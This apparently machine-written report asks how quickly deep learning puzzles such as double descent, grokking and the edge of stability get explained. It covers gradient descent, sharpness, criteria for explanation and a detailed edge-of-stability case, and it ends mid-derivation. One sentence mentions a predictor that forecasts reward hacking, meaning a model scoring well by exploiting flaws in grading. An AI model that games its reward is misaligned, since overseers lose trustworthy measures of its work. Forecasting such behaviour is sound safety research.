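# How quickly puzzling deep learning phenomena have been explained

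## Training a neural network, and what makes a result puzzling

Deep learning is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. It underlies most current systems that recognize images or write text and code. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that engineers found deep learning's methods largely by trial and error. Theory still has little part in everyday practice. Researchers have also repeatedly found results that the theory of the day gave no reason to expect. For example, a network memorizes its training examples and much later starts getting new ones right, or a training procedure that should diverge keeps working. Some of these results now have good explanations, but others are only partly explained.

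### What happens in training

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights or parameters. A series of layers turns an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into a prediction. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and then applies a simple nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. Without the nonlinear function, the layers together would be equivalent to a single linear formula. The numbers computed between input and output are the network's internal features.

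Training starts from random weights. The training loss measures how wrong the network is: it averages a penalty, such as the squared difference between prediction and correct answer, over the training examples. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight grows. Gradient descent moves every weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss, over and over:

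$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for all the weights after $t$ steps, $L$ for the training loss and $\nabla L$ for its gradient. The number $\eta$ is the learning rate, or step size, which the person running the training chooses.

Computing the gradient over a whole dataset at every step is slow, so practitioners estimate it from a small random sample, called a batch, and take a fresh batch for each step. This method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), is noisy because each batch gives a slightly different gradient. Full-batch gradient descent uses all the data at every step. Almost nobody trains that way in practice, but it is useful for experiments because it removes this noise.

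Simon and colleagues point out that the architecture, data, loss and update rule are all known exactly, and that an experimenter can record every weight at every step. The equations that govern training are known, but its results are hard to predict because of the number of parts and the way they interact.

The test error is the network's error on examples kept out of training, and generalization is its performance on such examples. Anything that steers training toward simpler solutions, in the hope of better generalization, goes by the name of regularization. One common form is weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. With plain gradient descent it amounts to adding a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}$ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. The gradient of that penalty is $\lambda\theta$, so the update becomes

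$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

and every weight loses a fixed small fraction of itself before the usual step.

A network is overparameterized if it has more weights than it needs to fit the training data exactly. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, used an image classifier with 1,649,402 weights on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. The classifier had about 33 weights per picture. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, estimate that an exact fit takes roughly as many weights as the number of examples multiplied by the number of classes. That is half a million for CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, with about a million pictures and a thousand classes, it is a billion, which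 was more than many image networks of the time had. By the same estimate, today's large language models would not be overparameterized, since they have hundreds of billions of weights but train on trillions of words and word fragments.

Those language models are transformers, and two of the cases below depend on how a transformer works. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. For each token, an attention layer computes a score for every token up to and including it, and mixes in information from those tokens in proportion to their scores. The scores depend on the text, so the word "it" can draw on a noun two words back in one sentence and twenty words back in another. A unit that does this is called an attention head, and a layer runs many heads in parallel. A transformer alternates attention layers with ordinary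 layers, and training adjusts all its weights to predict the next token.

### Curvature and sharpness

The largest safe step depends on how strongly the loss curves. For example, the loss $L(x) = \frac{1}{2}ax^2$, with a single weight $x$, is a bowl with its lowest point at zero. Its slope at $x$ is $ax$, and its curvature, the second derivative, is $a$ everywhere. One step of gradient descent turns $x$ into $x - \eta a x = (1-\eta a)x$.

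Suppose $a$ is 20. With a learning rate of 0.09, the multiplier is −0.8. Starting from 1, the weight goes to −0.8, then 0.64, then −0.51. Every step overshoots the bottom but lands closer to it. With a learning rate of 0.11, the multiplier is −1.2, and the weight goes to −1.2, then 1.44, then −1.73, landing farther from the bottom each time. The weight converges when the learning rate is below $2/a$, here 0.1, and diverges when it is above.

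A real network has millions of weights, and the second derivatives of its loss form a square table, called the Hessian, with one entry for each pair of weights. The Hessian's eigenvectors are the directions in which the loss surface curves independently, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along those directions. Sharpness here means the largest eigenvalue, though papers on generalization have also used the word for several other quantities.

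*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates why the largest eigenvalue determines whether gradient descent diverges. The example is a bowl with curvature 20 in one direction and 1 in the other. At a learning rate of 0.11, the distance to the bottom shrinks by a factor of 0.89 per step in the shallow direction, but the steep direction diverges, so the whole run fails. A learning rate low enough for the steep direction would prevent this but slow progress along the shallow one.

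### Lazy and rich training

Networks can fit their data in two quite different ways, called the lazy and rich regimes. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) named the first. In the lazy regime, the weights stay close to their random starting values, so the network behaves almost exactly like a linear approximation of itself and its internal features stay more or less random. In the rich regime, the weights move much further and the network's features adapt to the task. Multiplying the network's output by a large constant leads to lazy training, because a tiny change to the weights then changes the output a great deal, and training can drive the loss down before any weight has moved far. With a small multiplier, the weights have to move much further to fit the same data, which leads to rich training.

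Simon and colleagues reproduced a small experiment by Chizat's group that shows the difference between the two regimes. They trained a network of 200 neurons to imitate one with three. With an output multiplier of 30, the weights barely moved even though the loss fell. With a multiplier of 0.1, the weights grew and bunched together along the directions of the three target neurons. Simon and colleagues compare the two regimes to the behavior of a metal bar, which springs back from a light load but bends permanently under a heavy one.

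Theorists like the lazy regime because they can solve it using well-understood linear models. But in an expanded version of their paper, Chizat and colleagues tested the convolutional networks that practitioners use for images and found that these did worse as they became lazy. They concluded that laziness was unlikely to be behind deep learning's successes on hard problems. A proof about lazy networks may therefore not carry over to ordinary ones, though there are exceptions. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained language model, happens in a nearly linear regime. *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes* (2024), a tutorial, calls understanding the rich regime as well as the lazy one arguably the major open problem on the way to a theory of practical networks. The two labels are also coarse, and *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich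 Dichotomy* (2025) is largely about how networks that learn very different features can all count as rich.

### Two expectations that failed

Statistics courses teach that a model that is too simple misses the pattern in the data, while one that is too flexible fits the random variation in its sample as well as the pattern, and so predicts new data badly. On this view, a graph of test error against model size is U-shaped, and the best model is at the bottom of the U. Belkin and colleagues quote a standard textbook as saying that a model with no training error is "overfit to the training data and will typically generalize poorly".

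Large networks often reach zero training error and still predict well. Zhang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier without weight decay or data augmentation, and it classified every training picture and about 86% of the test pictures correctly. Guessing would have scored 10%. The same architecture could also fit the training pictures with random labels, so it was complex enough to memorize them. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) traces the difficulty to the observation that the class of functions the learning algorithm can reach is not simple, yet it generalizes.

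The other expectation was that the learning rate should be at most $2/\lambda$, and ideally $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the sharpness. The one-weight bowl suggests this rule, and Cohen and colleagues trace it through decades of advice on training. Many proofs that gradient descent converges make a similar assumption. Researchers also commonly assumed that full-batch gradient descent, which has no noise, would lower the loss at every step. Cohen and colleagues found that on ordinary networks the sharpness rises to just above the largest value the rule allows and stays there, while the loss fluctuates from step to step but still falls over the long run.

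Neither finding refuted a theorem. The classical bounds on test error guarantee that a simple class of models will predict well, but they do not imply that a rich class will predict badly. The $2/\lambda$ rule is exact for a perfect bowl, but a network's loss resembles a bowl only close to any given point. In both cases people had treated a sufficient condition as a necessary one, which had done little harm with the small models of earlier decades. Theorists then had to explain what keeps a network from overfitting or diverging when the condition is not met.

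### What counts as a phenomenon

*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) takes its definition of a phenomenon from a workshop at the 2019 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), *Identifying and Understanding Deep Learning Phenomena*. The workshop sought "interesting and unusual behavior observed in deep nets" that researchers could isolate and study. On its web page, the organizers ask for "precise, reproducible phenomena" and for experiments that replicate or falsify them. Taken together, these descriptions define a phenomenon as a repeatable observation about trained networks that existing theory did not lead people to expect. A surprise that appears in only one training run, or that others can't reproduce, doesn't qualify.

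Jeffares and van der Schaar restrict themselves to what they call edge cases, which challenge intuition but rarely turn up in practical work. Several of the eight cases here are common. The edge of stability is the behavior of gradient descent just described, in which training proceeds at a sharpness that should make it diverge. In double descent, test error falls, rises and then falls again as a network grows. In grokking, a network suddenly begins to generalize long after it has fitted its training data perfectly. Induction heads are attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. They form abruptly early in training, and researchers have linked them to in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Batch normalization, a layer that rescales a network's internal values using the statistics of each batch, makes training faster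 and more stable, though researchers have disputed why. One case covers common training recipes that raise similar questions, chiefly Adam, an update rule that adjusts the step size separately for each weight, and learning rate warmup, which starts training with very small steps. The debate over flat and sharp minima is about whether solutions with low curvature generalize better. The last and broadest puzzle is why networks with more parameters than data generalize at all.

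### Why the speed of explanation matters

How long such puzzles last is of scientific interest, but it matters more urgently because companies and governments have to decide what to trust. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists gaps in scientific understanding as its first group of technical challenges: developers have trouble predicting what a training process will produce, and nobody can reliably explain why a system gave a particular output. Simon and colleagues add that it is hard to regulate a technology one cannot clearly describe. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the AI company Anthropic needs interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside a model, partly to anticipate how its training will shape the alignment of future models.

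Scaling laws, which are curves fitted to many training runs, predict a language model's overall loss from its size and computing budget before training begins. Individual abilities are much harder to predict. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, abrupt transitions during training break this kind of extrapolation. The review does report partial successes, including a predictor that uses measurements taken during training to forecast later reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting flaws in the grading). Its ROC-AUC is 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

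Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, consider whether explanation is still needed if forecasts of this sort keep improving. They want researchers to predict the outcome of training, intervene while it is under way, and eventually design it to produce the properties they want. But they warn that a curve fitted to past runs can predict a property without anyone knowing what drives it. Such a curve is useful if the next run is like the last, but much less useful to someone vouching for a model that is larger than its predecessors or trained in a new way, which is when assurance matters most.

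The time it takes to explain these puzzles is informative because they are easy to reproduce, often on modest hardware, and have drawn a great deal of attention. By June 2025, the papers that introduced double descent, grokking and the lottery ticket hypothesis (the claim that a large network contains a small one that trains just as well alone) had 7,272 citations between them. If a puzzle that anyone can rerun in an afternoon stays open for years, a strange behavior that appears only in a very expensive model will probably not be explained any faster, unless the way people do this research changes. Jeffares and van der Schaar would object that some of these puzzles have no bearing on deployed systems. They note that grokking appears mostly on small algorithmic datasets, and that attempts to find it in realistic settings had failed when they wrote. They see little use in explaining such a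 phenomenon for its own sake, and more in using it to test general theories. That is a fair reason not to treat every case as a safety problem.

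## When a phenomenon counts as explained

Measuring how long a phenomenon took to explain requires deciding when it was explained, and the date of the first paper to offer an explanation is a poor guide. Nguyen (2026) notes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that several plausible explanations can fit the same behavior of a deep learning system, and that researchers propose many of them only after seeing the behavior. Some will be wrong, and others will hold only in the small model they were worked out for. Five tests help tell them apart.

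### Five tests

For example, gradient descent on the one-weight bowl with curvature $a = 20$ diverged at a learning rate of 0.11, and the explanation was that this rate is above $2/a = 0.1$.

An explanation must first reproduce the observation. This one does, but that is weak evidence, since whoever proposes an explanation has usually seen the observation and made sure the explanation fits it. Intervention is a harder test. If the learning rate is the cause, lowering it to 0.09 and changing nothing else should stop the divergence, and it does.

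The explanation should also correctly predict numbers for systems that weren't used to develop it. For a bowl with curvature 50, the rule puts the limit at 0.04, and a run does converge at a learning rate of 0.039 but not at 0.041. The explanation should predict when the effect will be absent, which here is at any learning rate below $2/a$. It also has to fit the evidence better than other explanations. For example, the run still diverges if the weight starts at 0.01 instead of 1, going to −0.012 and then 0.0144, so the cause isn't that the weight started too far from the bottom.

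The same rule works less well for real networks, which keep training at a sharpness where it predicts they can't. In deep learning, explanations often pass all five tests in one system and fail in another. Nguyen contrasts the field with physics, where the same law of gravity applies at the Earth's surface and to the Moon's orbit. Few theories of deep learning apply as broadly. Nguyen's exceptions are scaling laws and the theories of infinitely wide networks, which predict how the best learning rate changes with a network's size.

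### Derivation and intervention

Two accounts of explanation from the philosophy of science bear on these tests. In the mid-twentieth century, Carl Hempel argued that to explain something is to derive it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*, his account requires that the derivation be valid, that its premises be true, and that at least one premise be a law of nature that the derivation needs. On this account, Newton's laws, together with the masses of the Sun and Mars and their present positions and velocities, explain where Mars will be next year. The derivation shows that the outcome "was to be expected".

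One problem with this account is that some derivations don't explain their conclusions. One can derive the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, the angle of the sun and the laws of light, and this seems to explain the shadow's length. One can also use the same laws and the sun's angle to derive the pole's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. Wesley Salmon gives the example of a man who regularly takes birth control pills. Men who do so never become pregnant, so one can derive that he won't either, but the pills aren't the reason.

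James Woodward's account, which is based on what would happen if something changed, handles both cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, C causes E on this view if some unconfounded experimental change to C would change E or its probability. A good explanation shows how the outcome would have differed under other conditions. The man would not be pregnant without the pills either, so they don't explain why he isn't.

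On Woodward's account, explanation also comes in degrees. Under Hooke's law, a spring pulls back in proportion to how far it is stretched. The law fails if the spring is stretched too far, but it is still explanatory within its range. Newton's law of gravitation explains a falling body more deeply than Galileo's law does, because it also gives the rate of fall for a heavier Earth or a greater height. Covering more systems does not by itself make an explanation deeper. A statement that combines Galileo's law with Boyle's law of gases applies to more things than either law alone, but it explains the pressure of a gas no better than Boyle's law does.

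The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) distinguishes the results a theory predicts from those it accommodates. In the early literature, a prediction was a consequence of the theory that nobody had verified when the theory was constructed, while an accommodated result was already known. Predictivists hold that predictions support a theory more strongly, though most grant that accommodated results give some support, according to *State of the field*, a review of the debate. The distinction is easy to apply to neural networks, because a researcher who doubts a theory can test it by training a network that its inventors never used.

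### The prime-number theory

Jeffares and van der Schaar apply a similar distinction to deep learning. They draw on Karl Popper, who in 1935 criticized hypotheses added to a theory only to restore its agreement with experiment. They call a hypothesis narrow and ad hoc if it fits the setting of one phenomenon so closely that it has no reliable implications elsewhere. A broad explanatory theory concerns some general aspect of deep learning, such as how performance changes with model size, and a phenomenon can lead people to revise or reject it. Double descent did this to the theory that test error follows a U-shaped curve as models grow. If test error can fall a second time, a practitioner who finds that a larger model does worse may still have reason to try an even larger one.

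To illustrate the narrow kind, they invented a theory. They rounded every weight in a network to the nearest whole number and counted how many were prime. In one experiment they made the network larger until it showed double descent, and in the other they trained a network until it grokked. Averaged over ten random seeds, the prime count followed test performance in both experiments, and computing it required no test labels. Their mock explanation was that hidden arithmetic symmetries in the data lead training to favor prime-valued weights.

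The real reason is the size of the weights. Neither 0 nor 1 is prime, so a network whose weights are all small has no primes. In the grokking experiment, most weights start close to zero and grow later in training, around the time test accuracy rises. The double descent graph shows the total number of primes, which also depends on how many weights there are.

The theory reproduces the two curves but fails every other test. Suppose a neuron that replaces negative values with zero has an incoming weight of 3 and an outgoing weight of 2. Doubling the first and halving the second gives 6 and 1, which removes both primes but leaves the neuron's contribution to the output unchanged. An experimenter could do this throughout a network and change the count without changing any prediction. The theory also fails on new networks, because if the weights start out spread between −10 and 10, many of them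 round to primes before training begins, when the network's predictions are no better than chance. The theory gives no condition under which either effect should be absent, and weight size explains the count better. The theory does cover two phenomena at once, but on Woodward's account wider scope alone doesn't make an explanation deeper.

*From Explainable to Explained AI* (2025) proposes a further criterion, that a good explanation is hard to vary. Its example is an image classifier that is meant to tell cows from camels but responds to meadow and desert backgrounds. If "airplane" replaces "meadow", the explanation no longer predicts anything. In the mock theory, by contrast, replacing "prime" with "even and greater than zero" would probably have little effect on the graphs.

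Jeffares and van der Schaar want researchers to prefer explanations that are likely to be useful elsewhere, and they answer three objections. The first is that curiosity is reason enough to do research. They reply that few people in deep learning work from curiosity alone, and cite a 2022 analysis of machine learning papers in which 96% appealed to performance and more than half to real-world application. The second is that many researchers already study these phenomena for their wider implications. They reply that typical papers don't follow the practices this would call for, though they admit that this judgment is subjective. The third is that nobody can know in advance which theory will prove useful. They reply that funding bodies have to make such guesses all the time, and that a noisy estimate is still better than chance.

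These replies concern what is worth studying, which is a separate question from whether a phenomenon has been explained. Jeffares and van der Schaar accept that two equally accurate explanations can differ in usefulness, so a correct explanation can be useless. The dates in the cases below therefore don't take usefulness into account.

### Standards for a whole theory

Simon and colleagues set standards for a theory of deep learning as a whole, which they call learning mechanics. They list seven:

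- Fundamental: it starts from a first-principles description of training.
- Mathematical: it makes unambiguous quantitative statements.
- Predictive: simple, repeatable experiments support its claims.
- Comprehensive: it covers the training process, the internal features and the final weights in a single picture.
- Intuitive: it is simple and makes deep learning less mysterious.
- Useful: engineers can build on it, for instance to reduce the trial and error in choosing learning rates.
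- Humble: it is explicit about where it stops working.

Scaling laws show how hard the third standard can be to meet. A language model's loss falls as a power law in its size, its training data and the compute used to train it. Theorists have proposed many explanations, most of which can produce some power law. Simon and colleagues regard predicting the exponents from first principles as the decisive test, and no framework can yet do this reliably in realistic settings.

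An explanation can be "comprehensive" in their sense and still leave out detail. They point out that a map at the full resolution of the world would be as large as the world. Jeffares and van der Schaar make a similar point about the training computation. Anyone with the weights and the data can calculate every internal value, the loss and the next update, and so "explain" whatever the network does. This calculation would even pass most of the five tests, since rerunning the training gives the right answer for any network and any intervention. But it reveals no general principle, so an explanation also has to be something a person can follow.

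According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an explanation of a network's internals should be faithful to the computation, legible to people, and broad enough to carry over to new examples. Meeting only two of these criteria is not enough. One test of whether an explanation is complete is to replace all the internal values it leaves out with values from a baseline and check whether the behavior remains.

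A theory could also meet the standards of Simon and colleagues without solving every puzzle. They expect their theory to break down in many small or handcrafted cases, and accept this in exchange for a simple picture of realistic networks. Grokking may be one of these cases.

### A theorem on which the accounts disagree

Suppose somebody proves that a linear model shows double descent, meaning that its test error peaks when the model has just enough parameters to fit its data and falls again as the model grows. Simon and colleagues note that linear approximations of networks also show double descent. It is less clear whether the theorem explains double descent in an ordinary network.

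On Hempel's account, the derivation probably doesn't explain the peak in ordinary networks. It is valid, but it assumes a linear model, and Hempel required true premises. Woodward's account is less strict. If adding noise to the data raises the peak in both the linear model and ordinary networks, the theorem has identified something the effect depends on. A philosopher might still ask whether this is a causal explanation. The same question arises for Euler's proof that whether a walker can cross every bridge in Königsberg exactly once depends only on how the bridges connect. People can change the layout by rebuilding the bridges, but the link between the layout and the possible walks is mathematical, and philosophers disagree about whether to call it causal.

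Nguyen accepts that a theorem can explain an outcome by making it plausible, as the central limit theorem explains why bell curves are so common. On this view, even loose bounds on test error help explain why networks usually generalize better with more data. Simon and colleagues value solvable models for the intuition they provide, but add that predictions from linearized networks often overestimate how much data a real network needs. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires explanations to be about a model's own causal mechanisms, so a theorem about linear models in general would not count as an explanation of any particular network.

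Choosing a single date for "explained" would mean taking a side in this dispute. Two dates avoid the problem, one for finding a mechanism in a simple setting and one for predicting the correct numbers in ordinary networks. The theorem would qualify only for the first.

### Five dated markers

Each of the eight cases ends with the same five markers:

- First sighting: the earliest documented observation, whether or not anyone then saw it as important.
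- Recognition: the paper that made the field treat the observation as a puzzle.
- Tested mechanism: a proof or an intervention confirms a proposed cause in at least one setting, often a toy model, which is a system simple enough to solve or inspect fully.
- Predictive account: a theory gives correct numbers for ordinary networks that nobody used to fit it.
- Settled: evidence has refuted the main rival explanations or shown them to be parts of one account.

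A lag is the number of years from recognition to a later marker, unless the text gives another starting point. A puzzle that has not reached a marker is an open case, and we know only that its lag exceeds the time elapsed so far. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with waiting times, can still use open cases.

This report dates a paper by its first public version, since formal publication can come much later. Belkin and colleagues, for example, posted their double descent paper in 2018, and a journal published it in 2019. Dating recognition and settlement still takes judgment, because it means deciding which paper led researchers to treat an oddity as a puzzle and which rival explanations were the main ones.

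This report has no marker for acceptance because acceptance is too hard to date. Textbooks and surveys record agreement some time after it has formed. In 2026 Simon and colleagues wrote that it is "now widely accepted" that infinitely wide networks can learn features, and the papers they credit with showing this date from 2018 to 2021. Agreement could have formed at any time between those papers and 2026, and at different times among theorists and engineers.

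An invented example shows how the markers work. A 2014 thesis on speech recognition includes a graph in which test error jumps halfway through training and then recovers, but mentions the jump only in a caption. This is the first sighting. In 2018 another group finds the jump on five datasets and calls it the hiccup, and dozens of papers follow, so 2018 is the year of recognition. Some researchers blame mislabeled examples, and others blame interference between two features that the network learns at different speeds. A 2020 paper proves that such interference causes a hiccup in a two-layer toy model and shows that the hiccup disappears when the slower feature is missing from the data, so interference is now a tested mechanism. In 2023 a formula based on measurements made before training predicts the timing of the hiccup in ordinary image and language networks to within 5%, which makes it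 a predictive account. In 2025 experiments show that mislabeled examples only make the jump taller, through a term already in the formula, and the case is settled.

The lags are two, five and seven years from recognition, or six, nine and eleven from the first observation. If the 2023 formula had needed adjusting for each network to give correct numbers, the case would still have a tested mechanism but no predictive account. It would remain open at the end of 2026, with a lag of at least eight years from recognition.

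## Edge of stability

The first case concerns the $2/\lambda$ rule from the one-weight bowl, which for a fixed learning rate $\eta$ sets a limit of $2/\eta$ on the sharpness $\lambda$. On a quadratic loss, the weight diverges even if the sharpness is only slightly above this limit. At a learning rate of 0.1, for example, the limit is 20. At a sharpness of 21, each step multiplies the weight's displacement from the minimum by $1-\eta\lambda = -1.1$, so after 50 steps the weight is more than 100 times as far from the minimum as it was at the start.

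### Sharpness climbs to the limit and stays there

Cohen and colleagues measured the sharpness throughout full-batch training. They trained one network, with two hidden layers of 200 neurons, on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. At a learning rate of 2/600, the limit was 600, and the sharpness rose for almost the whole run without reaching it. They call this rise progressive sharpening. At a learning rate of 0.01, the limit was 200, and the sharpness reached it partway through training. The weights then began to oscillate along the steepest direction with growing swings, as they would on a quadratic, and about 215 steps later the loss spiked. On a quadratic the run would have diverged, but here the loss came back down and kept falling in the long run, while the sharpness hovered at or just above the limit, a regime called the edge of stability.

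The learning rate determines where the sharpness stops rising. In another run, the sharpness had leveled off at a limit of 200 when the experimenters cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 at step 6,000. The sharpness immediately started rising again and leveled off at the new limit of 300.

The same behavior appeared in eleven fully connected and convolutional networks trained on the 5,000 pictures, with both mean squared error and cross-entropy, a loss that penalizes a classifier for giving the correct answer a low probability. It also appeared in a transformer trained on a small text dataset and in three standard image networks trained on all of CIFAR-10. With cross-entropy, the sharpness usually drops near the end of training, because this loss curves very little once the network's predictions are confident.

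Staying below the limit is possible but very slow. For a VGG, a standard image network, they computed the gradient flow, the path that gradient descent would take with infinitesimally small steps. Along this path the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To stay below the limit throughout, the learning rate would have to be below 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 steps, compared with 329 at a learning rate of 0.16. They also tried resetting the learning rate to the textbook optimum of $1/\lambda$ at every step, but this did worse than setting it to $1/\lambda$ at the start and keeping it fixed.

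### Earlier signs

Several groups had already seen parts of this. In 2018 Chen Xing and colleagues reported that full-batch gradient descent does not lower the loss at every step and that the weights bounce between the walls of a valley. The same year Wu and colleagues tabulated the sharpness of solutions found by gradient descent. Stability requires only that the sharpness be at most $2/\eta$, but the measured values were close to $2/\eta$, and the theory did not explain why.

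Stanisław Jastrzębski and colleagues came closest to anticipating the 2021 paper. In 2019 they found that under SGD the sharpness rises to a peak, which is lower for larger learning rates and smaller batches. When they removed movement along the steepest direction from every update, the sharpness rose further than usual, so that movement had evidently been holding it down. In 2020 they conjectured that sharpness grows for as long as training is stable. For full-batch training this amounts to the edge of stability, but they ran no full-batch experiments. The 2021 paper reported those experiments, gave a simple rule that held across many networks, and raised the question of how gradient descent avoids diverging.

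### How the oscillation lowers the curvature

A quadratic has the same curvature everywhere, so a quadratic approximation of the loss cannot describe a change in sharpness. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, therefore kept the next term of the approximation, the third-order one. Suppose the weights are oscillating around a center $\bar\theta$ along the steepest direction, the unit vector $u$, and are currently a distance $x$ from the center. The gradient there is approximately

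$$\nabla L(\bar\theta + xu) \approx \nabla L(\bar\theta) + x\lambda u + \tfrac{1}{2}x^2\,\nabla\lambda$$

The term $\nabla L(\bar\theta)$ is the ordinary gradient at the center. The term $x\lambda u$ changes sign whenever the weights cross the center, so it drives the oscillation but nearly cancels over two steps. The last term doesn't cancel because it contains $x^2$, which is positive on both sides of the center. It points in the direction in which the sharpness increases fastest. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so this term pushes the weights toward lower sharpness. Doubling the size of the swings makes this push four times as strong.

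Let $s$ be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$. Then, approximately,

$$x_{t+1} = -(1+\eta s_t)\,x_t, \qquad s_{t+1} = s_t + \eta\left(\alpha - \tfrac{1}{2}\beta x_t^2\right)$$

Here $\alpha = -\nabla L\cdot\nabla\lambda$ measures how fast ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and $\beta = \|\nabla\lambda\|^2$ measures how strongly the oscillation lowers it. The two equations produce a cycle with four stages:

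1. While the swings are small, the sharpness rises by $\eta\alpha$ per step.
2. Once the sharpness passes $2/\eta$, $s$ is positive and the swings grow exponentially.
3. When the size of $x$ exceeds $\sqrt{2\alpha/\beta}$, the push outweighs the rise and the sharpness starts to fall.
4. Once the sharpness is below $2/\eta$, the swings shrink until the push is too weak to stop the sharpness rising, and the cycle begins again.

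Damian and colleagues proved that, for a limited number of steps, gradient descent stays close to the path it would follow if constrained to keep the sharpness at or below $2/\eta$. The loss falls along the constrained path, and the swings around that path add only a bounded amount to the loss, so it can fluctuate from step to step and still fall in the long run. The proof assumes that the sharpness would otherwise be rising, that only one eigenvalue of the Hessian is at $2/\eta$, and that the loss's higher derivatives are well behaved.

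They also accurately predicted the loss and sharpness in real runs of two small image networks and a two-layer transformer. In some other experiments, especially with the logistic loss (a relative of cross-entropy), the fourth derivative was too large for the basic equations, so they had to use a more general version.

Other explanations appeared in the same year. Ma and colleagues proposed that the loss grows more slowly than a quadratic away from the minimum, which would keep the oscillations from growing indefinitely. Papers by Arora and colleagues and by Lyu and colleagues showed that the oscillations move the weights toward flatter regions in particular settings, such as gradient descent with normalized steps. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) constructed a simple function and proved that training on it ends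 with a sharpness just below $2/\eta$. Simon and colleagues describe self-stabilization as the more general quantitative account.

### The central flow

A network usually has several eigenvalues at the limit. The weights then oscillate in several directions at once, the oscillations affect one another, and the motion is often chaotic. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, avoided having to follow each swing by averaging over them. The average of $x$ is zero, so the term that drives the oscillation drops out. The average of $x^2$, which they call $\sigma^2$, remains. With one eigenvalue at the limit, the averaged weights follow

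$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\eta\left[\nabla L(\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\,\nabla\lambda(\theta)\right], \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{2\,\langle\nabla\lambda, -\nabla L\rangle}{\|\nabla\lambda\|^2}$$

where one unit of time corresponds to one training step. They found $\sigma^2$ by requiring the sharpness to stay at exactly $2/\eta$, and only one value does this. In the notation above it is $2\alpha/\beta$, the squared swing at which the rise and the push balance. Below the limit, $\sigma^2$ is zero and the equation reduces to the gradient flow. If several eigenvalues are at the limit, a matrix takes the place of $\sigma^2$, and similar conditions determine it.

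Geometrically, the equation removes the part of the gradient that would raise the sharpness above the limit, so the weights move along the boundary of the stable region.

In one test, a vision transformer was trained on a subset of CIFAR-10 at a learning rate of $\eta = 0.01$. The sharpness reached 200 at around step 2,900, and a second Hessian eigenvalue did so at around step 3,600. The real weights stayed close to the central flow throughout, while their distance from the gradient flow kept growing. The central flow also predicted the variance of the swings in each direction, even though the swings looked erratic. Adding $\sigma^2/\eta$ to the loss along the central flow predicts the smoothed training loss. Cohen and colleagues proved that the loss along this flow never rises, so a jagged loss curve is a steady decline plus the effect of the swings.

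They tested six architectures, three on images and three on a sorting task, with both mean squared error and cross-entropy. The flow has no constants to fit to the training run. It becomes less accurate at large learning rates and after large loss spikes, and tends to do somewhat worse with cross-entropy. All the networks were small because computing the flow takes a lot of computation. They expect the flow to work at larger scale, since the edge of stability looks much the same there, but they couldn't test this directly.

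The central flow predicts the path of the weights, the variance of the oscillations and the loss. Its derivation is informal and takes the plateau in sharpness from experiment, so the central flow relies on self-stabilization to explain why the sharpness levels off.

### Deriving the plateau

Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, proposed a model in which the plateau is a result. It has three equations, for the center of the oscillation, its direction and its size. The center moves with the average of the gradients at the two ends of a swing, and the direction turns toward the steepest one. The size $x$ follows

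$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \left(\lambda - \frac{2}{\eta}\right)x$$

so it grows when the sharpness is above the limit and shrinks when it is below. Together the equations reproduce the self-stabilization cycle, including the overshoot when the sharpness first reaches the limit, which the central flow averages away. At its coarsest setting the model costs about three times as much to run as gradient descent, and it doesn't need the repeated eigenvalue calculations of the central flow.

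Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, looked for conditions under which the central flow is the exact limit of gradient descent. He wrote the loss as $g + \varepsilon h$, where $g$ is a steep-sided valley and $\varepsilon h$ is a gentle slope along its floor. His smallest example has two weights, $x$ and $y$:

$$g = \tfrac{1}{2}(y+x)x^2, \qquad h = -x-y$$

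The floor of the valley is the line $x=0$, and the curvature across the valley at that line is $y$. With $\eta = 0.3$ the limit is $2/0.3$, or about 6.67. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, one step of gradient descent is

$$x \to (1-0.3y)\,x - 0.45x^2 + 0.003, \qquad y \to y + 0.003 - 0.15x^2$$

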